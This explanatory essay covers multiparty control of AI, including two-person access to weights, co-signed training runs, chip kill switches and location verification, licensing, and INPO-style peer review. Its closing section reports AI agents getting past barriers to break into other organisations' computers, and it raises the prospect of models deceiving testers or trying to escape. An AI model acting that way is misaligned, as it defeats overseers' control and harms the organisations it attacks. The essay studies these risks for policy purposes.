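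The United States can't disable its nuclear missiles after launch. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who explains that test missiles usually carried explosives that could destroy them remotely if they flew off course. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put such devices on operational missiles because the Soviets might have found a way to detonate them all in midflight, disarming much of the American force during a war. A stolen control that can only stop an AI model is less dangerous because the developer can restart the model. Launch-style restrictions make more sense for steps the developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

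## Dual control for AI and who would hold the keys

A company or a government could require a second key for publishing a model's weights, copying them, starting a training run or keeping the chips running. Rival governments could share control of any of these steps. Some companies already have two-person rules for their weights, but the more ambitious schemes are still proposals.

| Step | Who would hold the keys | What a missing key would block | Position at the end of 2026 |
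|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights | Two employees of the developer | Access to the file | Some developers require it |
| Starting a large training run | The developer and a regulator, auditor or international body | The run | Proposal |
| Running AI chips | The chips' owner and a regulator or chipmaker | The chips' operation | Proposal; Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips are |
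| Any of these, between rivals | Two or more governments | Whatever they agree to control | Proposal |
| Releasing a model | The developer and a regulator | The release | China requires a state assessment for many services; American developers mostly decide alone |

### Two people for the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels" in a 2024 report, because a thief who copies them can abuse the model almost without restriction. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states with enormous resources.

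The top level, SL5, is meant to defend against those states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe it as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it, which suggests that developers have not reached it yet.

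Two-person access is a much more modest measure, and some developers have adopted it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from more than one person. In May 2025, Anthropic announced two-party authorisation for access to its weights. Stronger plans also group employees by level of access, and vet and monitor those with the most access more closely.

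A second key makes sense here because refusing a legitimate request delays an engineer by an hour or two, while approving a bad one could let someone steal a copy of the weights that nobody can retrieve. The rule can only cover exceptions, such as an engineer who wants to move the file to another machine, because the developer's servers read the weights whenever a customer asks the model a question. It does nothing against a hacker who takes over both employees' accounts.

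A company's methods are harder to secure than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how that makes AI systems better, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation or pick it up by glancing at a screen. Knowing the launch procedure doesn't give a former Air Force launch officer a missile, but a researcher who leaves with a developer's methods can help a competitor that has enough chips train a similar model. Requiring two people to approve access to the original weights won't prevent that.

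### A second signature for a training run

If creating a model is itself dangerous, someone has to be able to block the training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a way to do this, modeled on permissive action links. Its 19 authors, who include researchers at OpenAI and several universities, disagree about which of the paper's ideas would be desirable.

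The scheme would divide control over the "start switch" of a large training run. The developer would tell the other keyholders what it planned to train. Each keyholder who approved would add a digital signature that nobody else could produce, and the chips would start only after verifying all the signatures. The other keyholders might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The same arrangement could cover very large jobs that use a finished model.

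Sastry and colleagues describe permissive action links as locks that several authorised people must open, which conflates the links with the two-person rule. Their proposal for AI does combine the two, pairing a hardware lock with a rule about how many people must open it.

The keyholders would also have a harder job than a missile crew, which checks only that an order is genuine. A regulator would have to judge whether a run was safe before anyone knew what the finished model could do. It would need detailed information about the developer's plans, some of which competitors and foreign governments would want. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a run stayed below a certain size while keeping its design secret. The paper says this needs more research.

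Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. They say it could spread power by keeping one reckless developer from imposing huge risks on everyone else, but it could also give enormous power to each party with a veto. They point out that well-meant veto rights in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that served the goals the vetoes were meant to protect.

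Suppose that five bodies must all approve a run, and that each independently refuses a harmless one 10 percent of the time. Together they would block 41 percent of harmless runs (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring any three of the five signatures would cut this to less than 1 percent. But if each body also has a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous run, requiring only three signatures would let through almost 6 percent of those, compared with 0.03 percent when all five must agree. The choice depends on how bad a dangerous run would be, which is what people disagree about most.

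Governments have since moved closer to monitoring training than to sharing control of it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but not to get its permission before training. California's vetoed SB 1047 wouldn't have required a second party's approval to start training either. The United States has gone further against foreign developers. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule took a first step towards denying Chinese companies access to chip clusters that could train advanced models, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

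A cheaper version of multiparty control would need no new chips. Cloud companies already control who uses their machines, so a regulator could tell them to provide large amounts of compute only to developers who have submitted the results of an audit. Sastry and colleagues would leave the decision to the regulator, since a cloud company makes money when it approves a customer. The rule would work reasonably well for developers that rent their compute, but it would do little about a company that owns its data centres unless it also covered the company's own use of them.

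### Locks in the chips

The 2024 paper also describes a lock that could interrupt work already under way. Each chip would hold a digital licence that a regulator renewed periodically. The chipmaker would run the system. A chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop, so the regulator could shut down a data centre by not renewing its licences.

Such a mechanism would put a great deal of power in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might use it to disable computing infrastructure. NVIDIA, whose chips dominate the market, made a similar objection in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a remote off switch would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers", because anyone who found a way to operate it could disable chips in scanners, air-traffic systems and cars. It compares the switch to a car dealer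 keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The company's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip protected messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government abandoned the project.

NVIDIA was responding partly to the Chip Security Act, a bill about smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by using shell companies in countries such as Malaysia to import chips legally, then relabel them and send them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that some shipments contain 10,000 chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way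 to verify where exported chips were. An early version also told the department to study mechanisms that could check what a chip was doing, slow it down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. So NVIDIA had some reason to worry about kill switches, even though the bill didn't immediately require one.

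Verifying a chip's location is much less intrusive. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond) and t is the time for the round trip. A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur were really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. The method assumes that no other machine can answer in the chip's place.

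*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for it, makes this distinction its main reply to NVIDIA. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles without revealing what it was computing, and a chip that had been moved would keep working. Unlike the Clipper Chip, it would need only a software update and would give nobody access to private data. Trade associations had objected that the technology was untested on a global scale. The center replies that they can't oppose its deployment and then complain that it hasn't been deployed, and that working prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

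The center has the stronger argument about location checks. NVIDIA's list of scanners and radar systems is also largely irrelevant, because the June 2026 text of the bill, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. But the center overstates its case when it says the bill bans kill switches. The text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require one, and it does not change the Secretary's other powers. A future administration that wanted a kill switch would need authority from another law.

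Huizenga's version is milder than the original in other ways. It gives the department a year instead of 180 days, accepts regular audits of a customer's premises as an alternative to electronic checks, and lets the Secretary waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, where the biggest American developers do much of their training. The bill could therefore help keep chips out of China, but it gives nobody the power to block a dangerous domestic training run.

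By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The same week, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. An industry group that included NVIDIA had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

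The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence package, is closer to dual control. The administration now decides case by case which chips China can buy. The act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports and block sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

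### Sharing a lock with a rival

A lock that only the United States or only China controls can't reassure the other country. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding approached the question of whether the two could share one by examining cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure.

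Ding finds that the outcome depends on how complicated the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. For a complex safeguard, engineers from both countries have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its weapons. He applies this to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

An AI lock would almost certainly count as complex, because it would have to work with the chips, the software that connects them and the programs that train the model. Chinese engineers would want to examine the design for hidden controls before relying on it. American officials would worry that the examination would teach those engineers how to build better chips or defeat the lock. A simple procedure, such as having two employees approve a transfer of weights, is much easier to share because one country can describe it to another without handing over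 hardware.

Suspicion of this kind is common. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American technology in their warheads might contain a secret off switch. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that in 2025, after the US lifted restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 chips, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether they had a backdoor, which NVIDIA denied. A chip with an acknowledged American lock would cause more suspicion than a commercial chip without one.

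The trust Ding considers necessary has also declined. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026, and informal meetings like these may be the most realistic place to start discussing AI safeguards.

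A treaty on shared locks would require a political bargain as well as engineering work. One author in Hatz's review contrasts the failed Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the bomb. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like. Another study in the review finds that investments in safety can increase risk by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner. A shared lock could have this effect if governments trusted it too much.

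### Chief executives and presidents

In the United States, the decision to release a model usually belongs to its developer, and in practice often to one person. An article in War on the Rocks compares the heads of the leading AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, because in both cases a single person makes a decision that could affect millions. The article accepts that a released model won't kill millions of people in half an hour. The harm would come later, when people misused it on a large scale.

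According to the article, the president is subject to better checks than AI executives are. Voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, the 25th Amendment provides for removing one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Employees resign in protest and call for regulation, but the executives keep the final say. One of Altman's former colleagues told another that Altman was not the person "who should have his finger on the button", according to a New Yorker profile cited in the article. In the article's account, Amodei himself argued against sole authority when he asked for the government to have the power to block risky models.

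The lack of a mandate is a difference, but the article overstates the checks on the president. Nobody can legally overrule a president's launch order, and impeachment takes weeks or months, so it can't stop an order that officers carry out within minutes. Chief executives do have people above them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The government can also overrule a chief executive, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

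The comparison with sole authority to launch nuclear missiles is most convincing when a chief executive decides to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall published weights or a launched missile.

### State control and the fear of abuse

Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, bases his case for government ownership on the race between AI developers. He argues that companies can't restrain themselves because each fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, and that governments hold back from restraining them because they fear being overtaken by China. He points out that drug companies face commercial pressure too, but aren't allowed to sell a drug until it has passed years of trials.

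His account of the race is persuasive, but having the European Union buy Anthropic, as he suggests, wouldn't end it. Anthropic's competitors would still be privately owned and might move faster if the new owner slowed the company down. A reader of Daalder's essay raises a similar doubt and would prefer an agreement built around the United States and China.

Public ownership also doesn't create a second key. The US government has always owned its nuclear weapons, yet it gave one person the authority to use them. A state can divide control among its own institutions, as the United States did from 1947, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and the armed forces had to ask for them. But the military gradually gained custody over the next two decades, because officers wanted the weapons nearby in case of war. A government that depended on AI for its defence would face the same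 pressure.

Another of Daalder's readers thinks governments don't need to buy anything, because they could freeze the bank accounts of the people who own AI companies. He means this to be reassuring, but it will alarm people who distrust the state, since a government could also freeze the accounts of an owner who criticised it.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense already supports this concern. The company lost its contract with the department after it refused to give way over the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. War on the Rocks reports that the department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the courts have called unlawful. If the department had been able to veto Anthropic's next training run, it could have threatened to do so during the negotiations, and a court might have had no formal decision to review.

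Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register with regulators before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. The same rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A government that can block models for helping people build weapons can also use that power to block models for discussing a massacre, unless the law clearly separates the two.

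Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute could help governments suppress dissent, and that companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. They recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing, using such controls only for risks where acting after the harm would be too late, and regularly reviewing which technologies the rules cover. Legal safeguards would also help, such as requiring the keyholder to give reasons for each refusal and having refusals lapse after 30 days unless a court extends them.

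Even a temporary refusal gives a government leverage. If idle chips cost a developer $4.8 million a day, as in the earlier illustration, a 30-day refusal would cost it $144 million unless it had other work for the chips. A company might make political concessions to avoid that. A veto over publishing weights would give officials less leverage over a developer that sells access to its model, because it could keep selling access while it waited. The veto would hurt companies whose whole business depends on open-weight models much more, so they would be the most vulnerable to a hostile regulator.

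## Licences, inspection and peer review in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Governments can already block new aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Officials could abuse this power too, but a published procedure makes that harder, because the company knows in advance what it has to prove and a court can examine the reasons for a refusal. Most serious proposals to license AI copy one of these procedures. Airlines and reactor operators also have to keep looking for dangers after approval, and American nuclear companies send experts to inspect each other's plants.

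### Approval before use

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, a list of every requirement the aircraft must meet, including special conditions for features that no existing rule covers. They then agree on a test or calculation to check each requirement. The manufacturer loads the wings beyond anything it expects in service, runs the engines in extreme conditions and flies prototypes. The FAA issues the certificate if it finds that the results satisfy every requirement. Any significant change to the design needs new approval.

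Much of the evidence comes from calculation. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this by trial, and the same is true of the similar limit for nuclear warheads. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If either of two independent systems can keep the aircraft safe, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is (1/100,000)², or one in 10 billion.

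Nobody understands the human body well enough to predict a medicine's effects without testing it, so drug companies test on gradually larger groups of people. They start with laboratory and animal studies of toxicity and dose. Phase 1 trials then look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials give the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials, with hundreds or thousands of patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits all the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating AI in a similar way, reports that the FDA's experts have six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. Because of this order, a poisonous drug will probably harm a few closely watched volunteers rather than the public.

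A reactor licence covers both the reactor and how the company will run it. Under the traditional procedure, the company needs a permit to build the plant and a licence to operate it. It has to analyse possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the plant would survive them. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an independent advisory committee review the analysis, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The NRC also licenses each person who works at the controls.

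*Certified Safe* follows the FAA's procedure most closely. Its four-stage scheme would cover any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold.

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timeline and an estimate of how the model's abilities will progress. The regulator checks the developer's safety and security measures and authorises the run.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a certification basis and a plan of experiments.
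3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue.

The scheme's best feature is that it starts before training. A certificate required only for release would have come too late for the worst incidents of 2026, which happened during testing and training. *Certified Safe* gives theft as another reason to start early, since a spy can steal a model before its release.

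When the proposal appeared in 2024, the only federal measures on the most capable models were reporting requirements in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Stoica (2026) recounts in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for testing and approval before release, and that he abruptly postponed signing an order that would have increased oversight. Amodei's plan revived the aviation model the following month.

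Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also chairs several AI companies, thinks approval is the wrong approach. A regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task people might give a model, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. Some of those tools won't exist until after the test.

Even if a regulator could list every use, it would need an enormous number of tests. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of tasks. The chance that it passes n tests without doing so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest p that the clean results can't reasonably rule out:

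(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that does nothing dangerous in 10,000 tests could still have a 0.03 percent chance of doing something dangerous on any given task. If it handles 5 million tasks a day, it might then do something dangerous 1,500 times a day. Showing that it would do so at most once a day would take 15 million tests with no dangerous result. These figures assume that the tests resemble real tasks and that the model can't tell the two apart.

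Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, about 74 percent of trials with 3,000 patients will include no cases of it. The FDA approves drugs anyway and relies on doctors' reports to find rare effects later. But a drug stays the same after approval, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, quotes two experts who see no parallel in nuclear weapons to releasing a general capability that its users can improve.

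Stoica's objection is strongest against a certificate that declares a model safe in general. Amodei's plan calls for narrower tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If experts try hard for months and get no useful help from the model, that is decent evidence that amateurs won't either, whatever task or tool they choose. It is still much weaker than the evidence that an aircraft wing is safe, because nobody can break a model down into parts with known failure rates.

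Requiring approval can also delay useful products or keep them off the market, and accident statistics don't count those lost benefits. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter US drug rules from 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists attribute part of the decline to a shortage of new discoveries, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries as well. Regulators usually get more bad press for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, which gives them an incentive to be too strict. An AI regulator would have the same incentive.

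### Safety management after approval

Airlines use a safety management system to find hazards that certification misses before they cause an accident. The FAA requires every large American airline to have one, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers. The airline makes a named executive responsible for the system and encourages staff to report anything that worries them. It ranks each hazard by likelihood and severity, decides what to do about it, and later checks whether the remedy worked.

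In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics across the whole industry. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation, because it values the information more than the fine.

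Stoica proposes a similar "AI Safety Management System". Independent assessors would continuously study how AI systems behave in real use, and companies with more autonomous or more widely used systems would have heavier duties. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection. Tests before release would remain, but only as a baseline. He compares this with how society handles crime. Everyone is capable of it, but the police don't lock everyone up in advance.

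The comparison leaves out the capabilities that governments restrict in advance. Someone who wants to keep explosives or grow dangerous pathogens usually needs permission, even with a clean record, because a single crime could do so much damage. An AI model that can help with either seems closer to the explosives than to an ordinary citizen. Stoica's proposal makes much more sense for a model that schedules deliveries or answers customers' complaints, where the company can correct most mistakes afterwards.

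A safety management system can also become mere paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but by 2011 it hadn't built defences against one that high. The paper recommends that AI developers record each decision to accept a risk and the reasons for it. This record won't make a company act, but managers are less likely to ignore a calculation if they have to sign the decision.

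### Three Mile Island and the institute that followed

The American nuclear industry began to inspect itself after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) traces the accident to an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction" at 4 a.m. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, led the 12-member commission that President Carter appointed to investigate.

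Pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as it should have. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument led the operators to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

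The building around the reactor contained almost all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear health effects. The industry still suffered badly. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

The same kind of valve had stuck open in a smaller accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at low power and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

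Kemeny's commission recommended in October 1979 that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, as NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts. By December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its jobs is to prevent another incident like the one at Davis-Besse. *Overview of INPO and its programs* explains that INPO studies reports from all the plants for problems that could lead to an accident and warns the other plants.

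INPO's other main job is peer review. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes a visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following the staff at work, then presented preliminary findings of five strengths and two areas for improvement. A written report and a grade came later. The plant's existing grade was 2 on a scale of 1 to 4, and it hoped for a 1. In earlier Senate testimony, INPO described a scale of 1 to 5 and said it had recognised 31 plants in the top category at its annual conference of chief executives.

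The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades nuclear plants, and an executive whose plant does badly has to face competitors who know it. The grades also affect the plant's insurance premiums. INPO doesn't publish its reports, so that staff will speak freely to the evaluators, but this also prevents the public from checking how tough the evaluators are.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Each company remains responsible for its own reactors, and the NRC is legally responsible for overseeing them, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees shows how much INPO depends on the NRC's legal power. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping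 on duty. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and the top executives left.

Safety at American plants improved over the following decades, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed, since the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. The NRC had its own failures, and Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) complained that it had left some "high priority" safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years.

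### An institute, evaluators and auditors for AI

David Victor, who studies innovation policy at UC San Diego and sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should build their own version of INPO. He would start with the big companies working in the United States and expand from there. He thinks peer review works because the reviewers know what to look for, and that reviewers without that knowledge can be worse than none. AI companies won't want to lend their best engineers to a shared institute, so he would hire from the many others who worry about keeping AI under control, and pay them well enough to stay.

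Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, similarly argues in Live Science that companies should evaluate each other's models before release, with independent auditors and a government ready to enforce the rules. He concedes that an industry body could become a cartel that uses safety as an excuse to keep out smaller rivals, or turn into "public-relations theater".

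Competition is a serious obstacle to peer review among AI companies. Most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an engineer who reviewed a competitor's safety tests might learn how to build a better model.

The oil industry shows how this can go wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential commission wanted a "self-policing entity like INPO" to supplement government regulation, according to Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*. The companies set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned that a lobbying group could not credibly police its own members.

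Victor is more worried that he sees no serious threat of regulation from Washington. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he says that almost every success in self-regulation happened because a government was ready to do something worse. Electricity companies, for example, organised themselves after a huge blackout in the northeastern United States because they expected onerous rules if they didn't. He also points out that INPO deals with the risks of operating a familiar technology, while some of AI's risks come from inventing new systems, for which genetic engineering may be a better guide.

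Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI work, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That model would work better with companies that refuse to join, because the law requires most brokers to belong and the authority can fine or expel them under the SEC's supervision.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could see a dangerous training run while it was under way, whereas an inspector who visits for two weeks every couple of years would probably miss it. Victor thinks embedded evaluators lack the independence they need.

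Nuclear and aviation regulators both rely on people who work inside the companies they oversee, but they differ in who employs those people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. They have an office on the site and can walk into the control room, and the commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff. The Federal Aviation Administration has far too few engineers to check everything in a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf.

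That arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A new control system could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous a false reading would be, and FAA engineers didn't fully understand the system they were approving. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Evaluators at an AI company would be much more like the NRC's inspectors if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could report a danger to the government without asking permission.

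The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord as such. Illinois has gone further by passing an audit law. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with the company's own plan will pass a bad plan that the staff follow faithfully, which is roughly the mistake Knight Capital's reviewers made.

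Voluntary promises may still have some legal force. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court reasoned that a radio would have cost much less than the lost cargo. Someone harmed by an AI system could use a similar argument against a company that had promised an outside audit and never had one done.

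Kierans and colleagues also suggest limiting liability for developers whose practices a federal body has certified, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear companies owe after an accident. This might attract companies that would refuse a duty with no benefit attached. But they acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the harm, and it would weaken a company's incentive to prevent catastrophes, as limited assets already do, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

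### Rules that followed disasters

Most of these regimes began as responses to disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common throat medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, but the FDA had only 60 days to object, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked. Congress changed both rules in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects. In aviation, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

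Governments have occasionally regulated a technology before it caused a disaster, but they have to expect to get some of the details wrong. Congress set up reactor licensing in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear power plant. Biologists who had learned to combine the DNA of different species paused some of their experiments in 1974 and met in California the next year to discuss precautions. Federal guidelines followed in 1976, still before any known accident. The government relaxed them over the following years as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

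A safety law can fail if it lacks technical content, as an 1838 American law on steamboats did. Steamboat boilers exploded often on American rivers in the early nineteenth century. According to John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to investigate the causes and proposed detailed rules. Congress left most of them out of the 1838 law, which called for inspections and skilled engineers without properly defining either, and the explosions continued. A second law in 1852 limited boiler pressure, required tests of each boiler and made engineers get licences. Deaths then fell. An AI law that requires "appropriate testing" without defining the tests would repeat the mistake of 1838.

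Britain's red flag law for road vehicles was specific enough, but it became a bad rule once the technology changed. The Locomotive Act of 1865 dealt with heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads. It set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker. When light cars arrived in the 1890s, the same rules held them to walking pace. In 1896 Parliament removed the walker for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

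For light cars, the rule almost certainly did more harm than good, because it removed nearly all the benefit of having a car at a time when there were too few cars to hurt many people. A law that made a person approve every step an AI agent takes would do much the same. But opponents of regulation sometimes forget that Parliament later brought back a speed limit. It abolished the limit for cars altogether in 1930, more than 7,000 people died on British roads in 1934, and in 1935 it introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns. The mistake of the 1890s was to keep an old rule for a new machine. To avoid repeating it, AI rules that specify a technology or a compute threshold should probably expire unless legislators renew them.

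### Whether AI allows a second attempt

Engineers in other fields learn from disasters by examining the wreckage and trying again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that AI developers won't be able to do this, because if they make a mistake with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to correct it. He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems first, but doubts that the lessons will carry over, because a more capable system can do things that the weaker ones couldn't, such as deceiving its testers successfully. The developers' first attempt to control a really dangerous system would therefore have to succeed.

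The incidents of 2026 support a partial reply to Yudkowsky's argument. AI agents got past barriers and broke into other organisations' computers but did fairly limited damage, and outside investigators published an account of the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Like the Davis-Besse accident, these incidents exposed a dangerous mechanism without causing a disaster. Developers can and should use them to improve their barriers. The argument still applies to any failure that appears only in more capable systems, and nobody knows how many of those there will be.

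People can also draw the wrong lesson from small accidents. On the day Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and the rig's owner were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to a worker. The record was real, but it mostly reflected care in preventing falls and dropped tools, which have little to do with why an oil well blows out. Similarly, a developer could get its agents to delete far fewer files by mistake without learning anything about whether a future model will try to escape.

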